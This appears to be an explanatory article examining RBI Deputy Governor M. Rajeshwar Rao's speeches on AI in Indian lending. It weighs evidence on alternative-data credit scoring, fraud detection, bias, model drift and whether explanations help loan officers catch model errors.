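# M. Rajeshwar Rao's speeches on AI and machine learning in Indian banking

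## Rao, the Reserve Bank and the four speeches

M. Rajeshwar Rao is an Indian central banker who served as a Deputy Governor of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) from October 2020 to October 2025. In four speeches between December 2023 and September 2025, he set out what artificial intelligence (AI) might do for Indian banking and what could go wrong. His hopes were mainly about credit, where software that reads payment records or tax filings might let a bank lend to people who have never had a loan. He worried that nobody could explain why the software had refused someone, that staff would stop checking it, and that many lenders would depend on the same few suppliers. In the last of the four speeches, Rao announced that the RBI would issue guidance on managing the risk from models, meaning systems that turn data into an output for a decision, such as a credit score. The RBI issued guidance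 on this on 3 December 2026, more than a year after he left.

### The RBI and Rao's place in it

The RBI sets monetary policy, manages the currency and the government's debt, and oversees payment systems. It also regulates and supervises banks and non-banking financial companies (NBFCs), which lend or invest without a banking licence. The RBI calls the institutions it regulates "regulated entities". Unusually for a central bank, it also has a mandate to promote development, which in practice includes getting credit to people and small firms that struggle to borrow. Its combined role as regulator and promoter of development gives it reasons both to want AI in lending and to be wary of it.

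The Government of India appoints Deputy Governors under section 8 of the Reserve Bank of India Act 1934, according to the announcement of Rao's successor (Reserve Bank of India 2025). Each of the four Deputy Governors oversees a group of departments. Rao joined the RBI in 1984 and spent a whole career there, including time as Banking Ombudsman in New Delhi, handling customers' complaints. Rao's first term as Deputy Governor began on 9 October 2020 and ran for three years. The Reserve Bank of India's *Deputy Governor* page records two one-year extensions, from 9 October 2023 and 9 October 2024. Shirish Chandra Murmu took over on 9 October 2025 (Reserve Bank of India, *Shri Shirish Chandra Murmu takes over as RBI Deputy Governor*, 2025), about three weeks after Rao gave the last of the four speeches.

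Rao oversaw the Department of Regulation, which writes the rules for lenders, throughout the period of the speeches, but his other departments changed. He started with six, which the Reserve Bank of India (2020) listed as regulation, communication, enforcement, inspection, legal and risk monitoring. By January 2025 he had eleven, including monetary policy. In May 2025 monetary policy went to a new Deputy Governor, Poonam Gupta, and Rao had six again, as Tax Management India's *RBI shuffles portfolios of dy guvs* (2025) reported.

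Rao did not oversee two other departments with a large stake in AI. The Reserve Bank of India's *Portfolios of Deputy Governors* (2025) lists the Fintech Department under T. Rabi Sankar and the Department of Supervision, which checks what lenders do, under Swaminathan Janakiraman. The Fintech Department supplied the staff for the RBI's main inquiry into AI. Rao could therefore promise rules with some authority, but he did not run that inquiry.

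### What Rao said, and to whom

Rao delivered *Innovations in Banking* (Rao, 2024) remotely to the annual conference of the Indian Economic Association on 22 December 2023. The speech first discusses AI in any depth in the tenth of its 26 paragraphs, after a history of Indian banking since independence and an account of the RBI's own projects, such as its digital currency. The AI section ends with ten things that lenders should attend to when they design AI systems, and this list became the closest thing to a checklist in Rao's speeches.

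Rao gave the next speech on 21 February 2025 at a conference in Mumbai held by the Indian Institute of Management Kozhikode, a business school, and the National Stock Exchange. The conference's theme was finance and "creative disruptions". In *Inaugural address*, Rao (2025) spent about a third of the time on AI and most of the rest on digital payments and access to finance. Rao had listed bias, privacy and opacity side by side in the first speech, but now traced most of the problems to a lack of explainability, the degree to which people can understand which factors produced a model's output.

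On 1 July 2025 Rao spoke at a conference for the 25th anniversary of TransUnion CIBIL, a company that collects repayment records from lenders and reports on borrowers. In *Bridging the credit gap*, Rao (2025) talked mainly about how India built its credit records and how lenders could keep them accurate and up to date. He discussed AI in one section, which was nearly all hopeful, and added a few sentences of warning near the end.

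Only the fourth speech, *Balancing Innovation and Prudence* (Rao, 2025), is almost entirely about AI. Rao gave it on 16 September 2025 at a banking summit in Mumbai organised by the business news channel CNBC-TV18. The summit's slogan included the words "AI-Powered, Credit-Driven", so the bankers in the audience presumably expected to hear about uses of AI in and around lending. Rao described nine, followed by eight kinds of risk. He also said that the RBI would widen its draft rules on credit models to cover models of every kind.

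The speeches are poor evidence of a personal philosophy of AI. In December 2023 Rao said, "I am no expert on technology", and limited the talk to what AI means for the economy and for finance. Each speech also includes thanks to RBI staff for "inputs", with nine people named across the four and none named twice. The acknowledgements don't show how much these people wrote, but they suggest that a different group helped each time. A point that recurs in several speeches, such as the need for a person to remain responsible for decisions, is therefore unlikely to be one drafter's enthusiasm. It could be either Rao's conviction or the RBI's position, and the texts offer no good way to tell which.

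Rao occasionally speaks in the first person. In February 2025 he promised to "share my views" and gave an opinion on why India's payment systems differ from those abroad. However, the RBI reprinted his first and last speeches in its own journal, the RBI Bulletin, and he announced policy in the last one. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, republished the July speech with a note that the views are the speaker's and not its own, but the note does not separate Rao's views from the RBI's.

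### Traditional and generative AI

In the first speech, Rao sorted AI into two kinds. Traditional AI does a particular task, such as making predictions from data, while generative AI produces text, images, audio or synthetic data. This division is common and useful. But Rao also said that traditional models can only "follow specific pre-set rules", which is wrong for a large share of the models used in lending.

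The description conflates what a system produces with where its rules come from. Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan. An employee could write a pre-set rule in the ordinary sense, such as refusing anyone who has missed two payments in the past year. Or the bank could use machine learning, giving an algorithm the records of many thousands of old loans and their outcomes. The algorithm starts with some weight on each fact about a borrower, predicts the outcomes, compares its predictions with what happened, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. It repeats this until further adjustment barely helps. No employee writes the resulting rule, and if the model is large enough, employees cannot easily read it.

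The model outputs a single number, the chance of default. It belongs with Rao's traditional AI because it generates no text or pictures, although it has learned its rules from data.

Logistic regression was a standard method of credit scoring long before the present AI boom. It multiplies each fact about a borrower by a weight derived from past loans, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025), written by a committee the RBI set up on responsible and ethical AI, dates the rise of machine learning to the 1990s. By then, according to the report, a system named Falcon was screening two-thirds of the world's credit card transactions. Generative tools reached the general public only in late 2022.

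Rao or the drafters knew this. Seven paragraphs after the faulty definition, the same speech contrasts older financial models, which have fixed settings, with AI models that "learn the rules" and change their own settings. The September 2025 speech also describes machine learning correctly. So the faulty definition looks like a slip, but a reader who relied on it would conclude that hidden reasoning and learned prejudice are problems only of chatbots, when a model that predicts defaults can have both.

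In Rao's defence, some of what Indian lenders call AI does only follow rules. The committee found that most institutions in its surveys relied largely on simple rule-based models, which do not learn, and moderately complex machine learning models.

Rao's account of generative AI needs a smaller correction. Rao reported, hedging with "it is said", that it has general intelligence comparable to a person's. The word "generative" describes the kind of output a system produces, not the range of its abilities, so a program that only draws pictures is also generative.

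### How much AI Indian lenders use

Estimates of AI use among Indian lenders range from about a fifth to more than three-quarters. They conflict less than they appear to, because hardly any two measure the same thing.

Rao twice cited a study by Goel, Raut and colleagues, published in the *RBI Bulletin* of October 2024, that counted how often AI-related terms appeared in the annual reports of 32 commercial banks from 2015-16 to 2022-23. Private and public sector banks started at a similar level, but the count rose about sixfold at private banks and more than threefold at public ones. Larger and better-capitalised banks tended to have higher counts. The study measures how often banks mention AI rather than how much they use it. The researchers acknowledge that a bank may mention AI because it is weighing the risks, or may use a great deal of AI and say little. Their dictionary of AI-related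 terms also includes "big data" and the "Internet of Things", so some of the increase may reflect general technological fashion. Rao used the study fairly, as a sign that banks attach growing importance to AI.

The highest figure is for chatbots. In September 2025 Rao said that RBI surveys in 2023 and 2024 had found AI-powered chatbots at more than three-fourths of banks. Chinmaya IAS's *AI chatbots’ advancement in India’s banking sector* reports second-hand, from an RBI study, that 11 of 12 public sector banks and 15 of 21 private ones had chatbots or virtual assistants by the end of June 2023. That is 26 of 33, or 79%, which fits Rao's figure. The group is narrow, though, because it includes only the big commercial banks, and a bank can have a chatbot on its website without using AI in its loan decisions.

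Rao also quoted an index from Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, in which nearly 70% of banking, financial services and insurance organisations had a company-wide AI strategy in the 2024 financial year. Some of these organisations may have had a strategy but no AI systems yet.

In its yearly review of banking, the Reserve Bank of India reported on an October 2024 survey that covered only generative AI. Of the regulated entities that responded, 45% were using it for tasks such as helping employees and summarising documents, and the other 55% were considering it. Nine in ten preferred to keep it away from critical systems such as core banking and payments.

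The FREE-AI committee drew on the broadest of the surveys. Between February and May 2025, the Department of Supervision surveyed 612 institutions, including banks, NBFCs and companies that buy bad loans, which together held close to 90% of the sector's assets. Only 127 of them, or 20.8%, were using or developing AI. None of the urban co-operative banks in the smallest class used it, and under 10% of those in the next two classes did. Of the 171 NBFCs, 27% used AI in some way. The committee attributed the gap between large and small institutions to cost, limited capacity and a weak business case.

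A second survey, by the Fintech Department, covered 76 institutions in more depth, including large banks, NBFCs and technology firms. Of these, 67% were "exploring" at least one use of generative AI. Officials followed up with technology chiefs at 55 of the 76 and found that most of these uses were experiments, such as chatbots for staff.

In October 2024, 45% of surveyed institutions were using generative AI, but of the 612 institutions surveyed a few months later, only 20.8% were using or building AI of any kind. The most likely explanation is the difference in samples. The later survey gave a small-town co-operative bank the same weight as the country's largest bank, and the October respondents were probably bigger on average. This equal weighting also makes 20.8% a poor guide to how much of Indian banking involves AI. Big banks are the most likely to use AI, so the share of customers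 who deal with an AI-using institution must be much higher, though neither survey measured it.

In September 2025, a month after the committee's report came out, Rao spoke of a "fundamental shift" in which AI had become part of how banks make decisions. The committee's numbers cast some doubt on this claim, which fits a few large lenders better than the sector as a whole. The 127 institutions and their peers had 583 AI applications in use or under development. Credit underwriting made up 13.7% of these, or about 80 applications, so AI had reached loan decisions somewhere. But customer support was the largest group at 15.6%, and the committee described most use as simple.

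Checks on the systems were even less common. Of the 127 institutions with AI, 28% relied on a human-in-the-loop, a person who reviews or makes the decision that a model recommends. About 21% monitored for drift, the loss of accuracy when a model's data, or what those data predict, change over time. Only 15%, or about 19 institutions, used tools that estimate which inputs drove a model's output. That last figure looks worse than it is, because a lender whose "AI" is a short list of written rules can explain a refusal without special tools. Lenders that use learned models do not have that excuse, but the survey results do not separate the two groups.

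None of these counts goes past May 2025, so they describe the lenders Rao was talking to but likely understate what those lenders were doing by the end of 2026.

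## The case for AI in lending, fraud detection and customer service

Rao's case for AI in lending started from how few Indians can borrow from a formal lender. In September 2025 he put the share of Indian adults with access to formal credit at about 25%, although some 80% had a bank account. The 25% figure comes from the credit-records company TransUnion CIBIL, and the other 75% presumably include people who never wanted a loan as well as people whom banks refused. Micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs) produced about 30% of GDP but received 18% of bank credit, and formal lenders met only part of their credit needs.

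Rao argued in July 2025 that one of the main obstacles to borrowing was the lack of a credit history. Lenders traditionally want collateral or a record of past repayment. A first-time borrower often has neither, and cannot build a record without getting a loan. Many such people turn to informal lenders, who often charge very high interest rates. Rao proposed using models to assess them from alternative data, such as payment records, utility bills or tax filings. He expected these data to become mainstream before long.

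Rao's successor, Murmu (2026), put the reasoning more sharply in *A Vision for Responsible AI, Resilient Banking*, arguing that a lender should not treat missing information as bad information. His example was a pilot project from more than thirty years ago that linked banks with about 500 self-help groups, whose members save together. The members had little collateral and no credit history, but they repaid well, and the programme now covers almost 100 million households. This supports Rao's premise that people without a credit history can be good borrowers. It also shows that AI is not the only way to find them, since the groups relied on people who knew each other's circumstances.

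### How alternative data reach lenders

In his February 2025 speech, *Inaugural address delivered by Shri M. Rajeshwar Rao* (2025), Rao gave transaction patterns, utility payments and online shopping as examples of alternative data. Some lenders collect much more. *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022) lists the data that most Indian instant-loan apps disclose collecting in their privacy policies, including the phone's location, model and storage, the borrower's reference contacts, and text messages from financial senders.

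The public systems Rao promoted carry more conventional records. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's instant payment system, was handling over 16 billion transactions a month by early 2025. A tea stall that used to deal only in cash may now have a dated record of many of its sales.

That record sits with the stall owner's bank, but the owner may want to borrow from another lender. The Account Aggregator framework, for which the RBI first issued guidelines in 2016, lets the owner share it. When the owner applies for a loan and consents to share certain records, an account aggregator passes them from the bank to the lender, whose model can use them to estimate the risk. The framework now also covers the network that holds firms' goods and services tax (GST) data.

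The Unified Lending Interface (ULI) gives lenders a wider range of data through one system. By December 2024, they were using more than 50 services on it, including land records from six states, satellite data and records of dairy farmers' milk deliveries.

Rao reported that by 6 December 2024, 36 lenders had joined ULI and had made over 600,000 loans through it, worth ₹270 billion. About 160,000 of these, worth ₹145 billion, went to MSMEs. The average loan was about ₹450,000, well above the ₹100,000 that Rao elsewhere used as the ceiling for a small personal loan, though a few large loans could have raised the average. Rao did not say how often AI played a part in the lending. He also did not say how many borrowers were new to credit or how many would have got a loan anyway, so it is unclear from these figures whether ULI has brought anyone into formal credit.

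### The nine uses

In September 2025 Rao listed nine uses of AI in and around lending:

1. Credit inclusion: judging people with no credit history from alternative data.
2. Turnaround time: reading bank statements, tax filings and invoices fast enough for a small firm that needs working capital.
3. Credit appraisal: finding patterns in transactions that suggest stable finances.
4. Customised credit: fitting a loan to what the borrower can afford.
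5. Early warning and provisioning: spotting borrowers in difficulty before they default.
6. Document management: reading handwritten papers and detecting forgeries.
7. Customer support and grievances: answering customers in their own languages and sorting complaints.
8. Loan servicing: proposing repayment plans and deciding whom to contact first about overdue payments.
9. Fraud and cyber security: flagging suspicious payments as they happen.

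Credit inclusion, turnaround time and credit appraisal largely describe the same use, credit assessment, in terms of its reach, speed and accuracy. Rao gave no results for any of the nine uses, so evidence for them has to come from elsewhere.

### What a model changes for a lender

A hypothetical example shows why a lender might refuse a whole group of people and how a model could help. Suppose 1,000 people apply for the same small loan and 15% of them would default. The lender earns ₹1,000 on each repaid loan and loses ₹6,000 on each default. If it approves everyone, it earns ₹850,000 from the 850 people who repay and loses ₹900,000 on the 150 who default, for a net loss of ₹50,000.

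With these numbers, a loan is worth making only if the chance of default is below one in seven, or about 14.3%. The group's average is 15%, so a lender that cannot tell the applicants apart will turn them all away, even though 85% of them would repay.

Now suppose the lender uses a model to rank applicants by risk and approves the 600 who look safest. Of these, 48 (8%) default. The other 552 bring in ₹552,000 and the defaults cost ₹288,000, so the lender earns ₹264,000. This illustrates Rao's case, because 552 good borrowers get loans they would not otherwise have got.

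But the 400 people whom the lender refuses include 298 who would have repaid. If the lender used payment records to identify 100 of the 400 with a default rate of 10%, it would earn another ₹30,000 by approving them, and 90 more good borrowers would get loans. The lender has little way of noticing the remaining good borrowers, because its accounts show the 48 defaults but not whether the people it refused would have repaid.

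### Evidence from Indian lenders

Researchers often judge a credit model by its AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

*Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring for the Millennials* (Agarwal, Alok and colleagues, 2020) examines about 417,000 applications to a large Indian app-based lender between 2016 and 2018. Credit scores alone had an AUC of 59%, not much better than guessing (50%). Information from applicants' phones, such as the apps on them and the number of contacts, did slightly better, at 60.4%. The most important result for Rao's argument is that phone data still reached 58% among customers with no credit score. A model that also used call logs reached 66%.

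The researchers then applied their method to the roughly 145,000 applicants whom the lender had refused. The lender would have approved 42% of them if it had accepted anyone with a predicted default risk of up to 10%, and 22% with a limit of 1%. Among actual borrowers, 12% defaulted. These predictions concern people who never got a loan, so they may be too optimistic if the lender had good reasons for its refusals that the data do not record. The lender also targeted young salaried people with smartphones, whose circumstances differ greatly from those of the rural poor. The biggest gain came from call logs, which are among the most intrusive data of this kind. Rao said in July 2025 that innovation should not compromise people's rights over their personal data.

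Ordinary payment records can also help lenders assess borrowers. Rishabh, in *Beyond the Bureau* (2024), linked 11,972 conventional loans taken out by small Indian businesses to a payment company's records of their card sales. He trained a model on 80% of the loans and tested it on the rest. The AUC rose by 5 percentage points when a few simple sales measures, such as the 90-day total and recent growth, were added to what lenders already knew. The gain was somewhat larger for borrowers with thin credit histories. But every firm in the data had already received a loan, so the study doesn't show whether using sales records would widen access to credit.

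Access to credit seems to depend on how firms take and make payments. Ghosh, Vallée and Zeng (2026), in *Fintech Lending and Cashless Payments*, examined applications to Indifi, which makes unsecured loans to small businesses, and controlled for factors including size, location and the owner's credit score. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of cashless payments was associated with a rise of 2 percentage points in the chance of getting a loan, from a base of about 20%. It was also associated with an interest rate half a percentage point lower and a default rate 2 percentage points lower. The researchers' explanation is that owners who divert money from the business avoid payments that leave a trace. That gives lenders good reason to look at payment records, but it is a problem for financial inclusion, because a sound business whose customers and suppliers insist on cash may look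 riskier than it is.

The broadest evidence on access comes from the launch of UPI in 2016. *Cross-Platform Digital Payments and Customer-Driven Data Sharing* (Alok, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses postcode-level data covering all consumer loans in India. It compares postcodes more exposed to UPI, where banks that joined early held a large share of deposits, with nearby postcodes where those banks held a small share, before and after the launch. Credit rose by an estimated 15% in the more exposed areas. The number of loans to people new to credit from fintechs, which lend mainly through apps, rose 83-fold. That rise was from almost nothing, but banks lent only a little more to such people. Default rates did not rise faster in the more exposed areas.

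This is good evidence that payment data can widen access without a large increase in bad loans, but it does not isolate the effect of AI, because fintechs could have used the same data with simple rules. The split between banks and fintechs is also less certain than the overall effect. The estimated rise in the value of bank lending was 14% in the November 2024 draft, *Open Banking and Digital Payments*, and 54% in the May 2025 draft, while the estimated overall rise was about 15% in both.

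In a randomised trial in the eastern state of Odisha, Kramer, Pattnaik and colleagues (2023, *Impacts of a digital credit-insurance bundle for landless farmers*) tested KhetScore, a scoring method that relies on satellite data instead of land titles. They reported in a later brief (2025, *KhetScore*) that farmers who could get loans and insurance on this basis, particularly women, were more likely to obtain both, but did not cut back on informal borrowing. The trial offered the scoring, the loans and the insurance together, so it cannot show how much the scoring contributed.

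National figures are less encouraging. Murmu pointed out in August 2026 that first-time borrowers' share of new commercial loans fell from 52% in 2022-23 to 42% in 2025-26, although lenders had richer data and better tools than ever. He suspected that the technology was improving faster at serving known customers than at assessing new ones. The share could have fallen without fewer firms getting a first loan, because existing borrowers may have borrowed more and every firm that gets a first loan counts as an existing borrower afterwards. Still, one would not expect a ten-point fall in three years if AI were already opening up business lending as Rao hoped.

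The RBI has continued to make Rao's case regardless. In the same month, Governor Sanjay Malhotra said AI could transform lending decisions as UPI had transformed payments, according to Outlook Money's *AI could transform lending like UPI changed payments* (2026).

### Early warning of borrower stress

A lender can keep using a model after paying out a loan. Rao said the aim was "not just to lend more but to lend better". In the systems he described, the model updates its estimate of each borrower's chance of default as new data arrive, so the lender can set money aside for likely losses and the borrower has some time to recover.

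Credit scores are slow to show that a borrower is in trouble because, as Rishabh explains, they typically change only once a payment is more than 90 days late. Sales data can show it much sooner. Rishabh updated the model's predictions every 30 days after each loan. Within 180 days, the predicted risk had risen by about 5 percentage points for loans that eventually failed and had fallen for loans that stayed healthy. Slowing sales growth was an important warning sign. Over time, broad totals became about as useful as individual transactions, so a lender could watch for trouble without seeing every sale.

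On this evidence, early warning is one of the stronger of Rao's nine uses, because a lender eventually learns how every loan it made turned out but never learns how the applicants it refused would have repaid. In *Marching ahead with Responsibility and Growth* (September 2026), Murmu told NBFCs and housing lenders to use AI more to detect early signs of stress in borrowers. Whether this helps borrowers depends on how the lender responds. It might offer an easier repayment plan or cut off their credit when they most need it.

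### Fraud detection

In February 2025 Rao contrasted AI with older systems that look for fraud using fixed rules. A bank might, for instance, block any transfer above ₹50,000 to a new payee after midnight. Fraudsters who work out the limit will send ₹49,000. A model trained on past frauds scores each payment on many details together, such as the amount, time, device and payee's history, so there is no single limit to stay under.

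Rao said that these systems "continuously learn", but somebody has to supply the new examples, and there are none of a new kind of fraud until victims or investigators find some. A system that looks for departures from a customer's usual behaviour can catch new kinds of fraud earlier, but people also do unusual things for innocent reasons. Wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the 16 billion monthly UPI transactions would produce 16 million false alarms a month.

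The Falcon system was already using machine learning to screen card payments for fraud in the 1990s. More recently, banks have begun pooling their information. Stolen money often moves through "mule" accounts at several banks, and each bank sees only part of the chain. Murmu described two RBI projects, MuleHunter.ai and the Digital Payments Intelligence Platform, that combine signals from different sources so that banks can act earlier. He gave no figures for how much fraud they have stopped.

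### Chatbots in Indian languages

Rao called chatbots and voice assistants in customers' own languages "a revolutionary change". Someone who struggles with written forms could ask aloud what a loan costs and hear the answer in Tamil or Odia. Deputy Governor Swaminathan Janakiraman made a similar case in April 2026 for customers uncomfortable with English or formal paperwork, according to JKBFSL's *AI can help improve credit delivery and contribute meaningfully to fraud detection* (2026). Rao also wanted AI to sort complaints and find common causes before more customers had the same problem.

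Murmu applied the idea to lending. He suggested that, with a borrower's consent, a recording of her describing her business in her own language could be used as evidence in the loan decision.

The evidence for AI in customer service is limited. Most big banks have a chatbot, but having one doesn't show much about how many languages it handles or how often it is right. The customers Rao most wanted to help are also the least able to check a wrong answer against the written terms.

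### Inclusion and over-borrowing

Models that reduce the cost of approving small loans also make it easier to approve too many. In January 2024, three weeks after Rao's first speech, Das (2024), then the RBI's Governor, said in *Governor’s interaction during Mint BFSI Summit & Awards 2024* that some lenders had models that issued approval letters automatically, and that some banks and NBFCs could not check applications carefully enough to justify how fast they were growing. He warned that gaps in model-based lending "can lead to a potential crisis". The RBI had already required banks to hold more capital against unsecured loans in November 2023, as the journalist Anup Roy reported.

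Swaminathan took up the theme in May 2024, in a speech published as the Reserve Bank of India's *Embracing Meaningful Assurance for Sustainable Growth of the NBFC Sector* (2024). Rao apparently attended, since Swaminathan greeted him at the start. Swaminathan told NBFCs not to be "blinded" by automated credit engines, and said that some had set their limits for unsecured and similar lending far too high. The engines followed written rules, so this was not strictly a warning about AI, but it applies just as well to learned models, which also rely on the past and can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

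The invented lender above shows how a good model could miss over-borrowing. The model predicts whether a person will repay this loan, not whether the loan will leave them better off. A borrower who repays by borrowing elsewhere is recorded as a success. If five lenders approve the same person in one week, each may be unaware of the other loans, because in mid-2025 India's credit records were still updated only once a fortnight.

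In February 2025, under the heading "Financial Inclusion not Financial Excesses", Rao accepted that digital lending could lead people to take on too much debt, and said there were already signs of excessive unsecured borrowing. He told lenders to make sure customers understood the risks of speculation and of borrowing to invest, and called for more financial education. This response seems too weak. Education may help someone who misunderstands a loan, but it does not help lenders find out that a customer is also borrowing from others, and the RBI's higher capital charge probably did more to slow their lending.

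Rao gave a better reply in July 2025, when he said that household debt had risen to about 43% of GDP in 2024 mainly because more people were borrowing, rather than because the average borrower owed more. Financial inclusion should have that effect, although an average can hide a group in trouble. Rao expected microfinance, meaning very small loans to poor households, to be among the biggest beneficiaries of AI. Yet the share of bad loans at specialist microfinance NBFCs rose from 2.0% to 4.1% in the year to March 2025, according to Business Standard. The reported causes were stress in the sector and difficulty recovering loans, not AI, but faster approvals were hardly what these borrowers needed most.

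## The case for caution: opaque models, weak oversight and shared failures

A lender can lend people too much, or it can use a model that misjudges them. In December 2023 Rao said that AI inherits the errors and biases in its training data. He accepted that people are biased too, but pointed out that two people can draw different conclusions from the same facts, and that institutions have procedures to catch prejudice. A bank that relies on one model loses the benefit of that disagreement, so a mistake about one type of applicant affects every applicant of that type.

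### Bias by proxy

Rao's example was an algorithm that might predict a customer's gender from shopping history, or ethnicity from location. A model may therefore still discriminate after a bank takes the obvious precaution of removing such facts from its data. Suppose a bank deletes gender from its old loan files and trains a model to copy its loan officers' decisions. If the officers turned down women more often, the model will learn that they tended to refuse people who bought certain things. It will then mark down women, along with some men who shop like them, because the purchases act as a proxy for gender.

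A model that learns from repayments will not copy the officers' refusals directly, but if few of the bank's past borrowers were women, it will have little evidence about women and will probably make more mistakes about them. Alternative data also introduce more proxies. A phone's location may help a lender assess someone with no credit history, but it may also reveal her religion or caste.

Removing the sensitive facts can make a model less accurate, which gives lenders a reason to keep them. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues built two versions of a lending model for an experiment. The version that used gender and nationality was 91.7% accurate, and the one without them was 84.5% accurate. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had no separate test data. They had first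 tried software that corrects for bias, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality together. Their "fair" version still used income, which could be a proxy for gender.

In September 2025 Rao added that biased models can also favour borrowers by understating their risk. He also cited a Supreme Court ruling that compulsory automated steps in video identity checks can shut out people with disabilities. This can happen even without biased data, if the process is designed as though everyone can complete it.

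### Is opacity the root of the problem?

Rao (2025) went further in the February speech, calling lack of explainability the root of bias, unfairness, and privacy and security problems. The argument depends on human review. A loan officer who cannot see why the model recommended a refusal has little to check, so the review becomes "mere rubber-stamping". Model drift also goes unnoticed. Staff come to rely on the system even when a case needs careful judgement, which Rao called automation complacency. A shortage of people who understand AI makes all of this worse, because even an explainable model has to be checked by someone who can understand the explanation.

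Much of this is plausible, but "root" is an overstatement. A written rule that refuses everyone from a certain district is easy to understand and may still be discriminatory. An app that copies a borrower's contact list invades her privacy whether or not anyone knows what the model does with it. Explanations can make such problems easier to find, but a lack of explanations did not cause them.

Drift fits the argument least well. Rao distinguished data drift, a change in the inputs a model receives, from concept drift, a change in what the model is trying to predict. Data drift occurs if a lender trains a model on salaried people in cities and then advertises to farmers. Concept drift occurs if a model treats falling card sales as a sign of a failing shop, but customers switch to paying by UPI and card sales become a poor guide to the shop's health. Rao connected drift with models that keep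 learning from new data, but a model that never updates is at least as vulnerable because it can't adjust to changing conditions.

Drift can quickly turn a good model into a bad one. The hypothetical lender in the previous section approved 600 people, of whom 8% defaulted, and made ₹264,000. If the default rate rises to 16%, the 504 people who repay bring in ₹504,000 and the 96 who default cost ₹576,000, so the lender loses ₹72,000. If it approves 600 people a month and takes three months to learn whether each group repays, it will have made three months of loans that lose ₹216,000 in total before it sees the first results.

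An explanation such as "card sales are falling" would not necessarily have helped this lender, because it sounds just as sensible after customers switch to UPI as before. The lender would do better to compare predicted defaults with actual ones, which it can do without understanding the model. Explanations become useful afterwards, for working out which input went wrong. Only about a fifth of the AI-using institutions in the FREE-AI committee's survey monitored for drift, and that seems a more urgent gap than the lack of explanation tools.

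### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

If Rao is right about rubber-stamping, explanations should help people reject a model's bad advice. Recent experiments mostly don't support this, and the one closest to his concern suggests that explanations make people worse at it.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people each judged ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then could change their decision after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore explanations, such as which facts about the applicant mattered most and what change would have reversed the prediction.

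| What participants saw | Final agreement with the AI | Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | Held firm when they were right and the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard of explanations | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chatbot | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chatbot that raised the user's own reasons | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
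| Chatbot using GPT-4 | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

People who saw explanations agreed with the AI more, even when they had initially been right and the AI was wrong. Those using the most fluent chatbot were the most likely to abandon a right answer in this way. Explanations, He and colleagues suspect, gave people an illusion of understanding. The differences in accuracy between groups were small enough to be chance, and every group did worse than the AI alone. A participant who always agreed with the AI would therefore have scored above average but provided no check on it.

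The participants were online recruits, mostly with no background in machine learning, and a trained loan officer might do better. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people rely less on AI if they have to decide before seeing its advice. The experiment applied this common safeguard to everyone, but the groups given explanations still deferred to the AI too often.

The type of explanation may matter. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) gave 288 people eight loan requests each. Explanations that showed how much each fact counted did not improve accuracy. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result ("with a smaller loan, this applicant would have passed"), improved it, but participants found them harder to understand. The benefit came mainly when the AI was right,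 so the study provides little evidence that counterfactual explanations help people catch errors.

Experiments outside lending are no more encouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance (following good advice and rejecting bad advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but found no sign that they helped people tell good advice from bad. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested 48 people on parole decisions. Explanations about fairness reduced agreement with the AI from 58.9% to 56.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

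The best evidence on professionals comes from the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, who recruited 1,411 people working in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a loan or a job. Some had no AI, some had advice from the "fair" model, and others had advice from a version that favoured men and Germans. Both models came with a grade for each of the applicant's characteristics, and the researchers told participants whether their model might lead them to discriminate.

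Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory model they favoured men. A warning was evidently not enough here, although *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings can make people less likely to pick up an AI's bias.

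The professionals often ignored the AI, even though most would have earned more by always following it, so this was not the complacency Rao described. They still followed it enough for its bias to affect their choices, and they overrode it partly to suit their own preferences. The experiment shows that an informed professional can be a poor safeguard even when the AI's recommendation is explained. It cannot show what the explanations contributed, because everyone with AI advice also saw them.

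According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Checking is sometimes easy in lending. If an explanation gives a monthly income of ₹4,000 and the bank statement shows ₹40,000, an officer can spot the error in seconds. But an officer can't look up whether an applicant will repay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's errors when a correction took extra work. A bank that makes officers write a memo for every override, but not for every approval, should therefore expect few overrides.

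The explanation may also be false. Lenders often explain a complex model by fitting a simpler one to its outputs, and the two may not work the same way. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes an explanation that attributes a decision to low income when income had no effect on it. The paper also warns that explanations of fraud alerts can teach fraudsters what to avoid, so the case for explaining a refused loan does not apply to a blocked payment.

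Explainability is still useful. Rao noted in 2023 that a bank may struggle to justify an adverse decision to a customer or a supervisor. An applicant who learns that the model used the wrong income can complain, and an auditor can look for proxies. These seem better reasons to demand explanations than the hope of keeping a busy loan officer alert.

### Cheap automated loans and human responsibility

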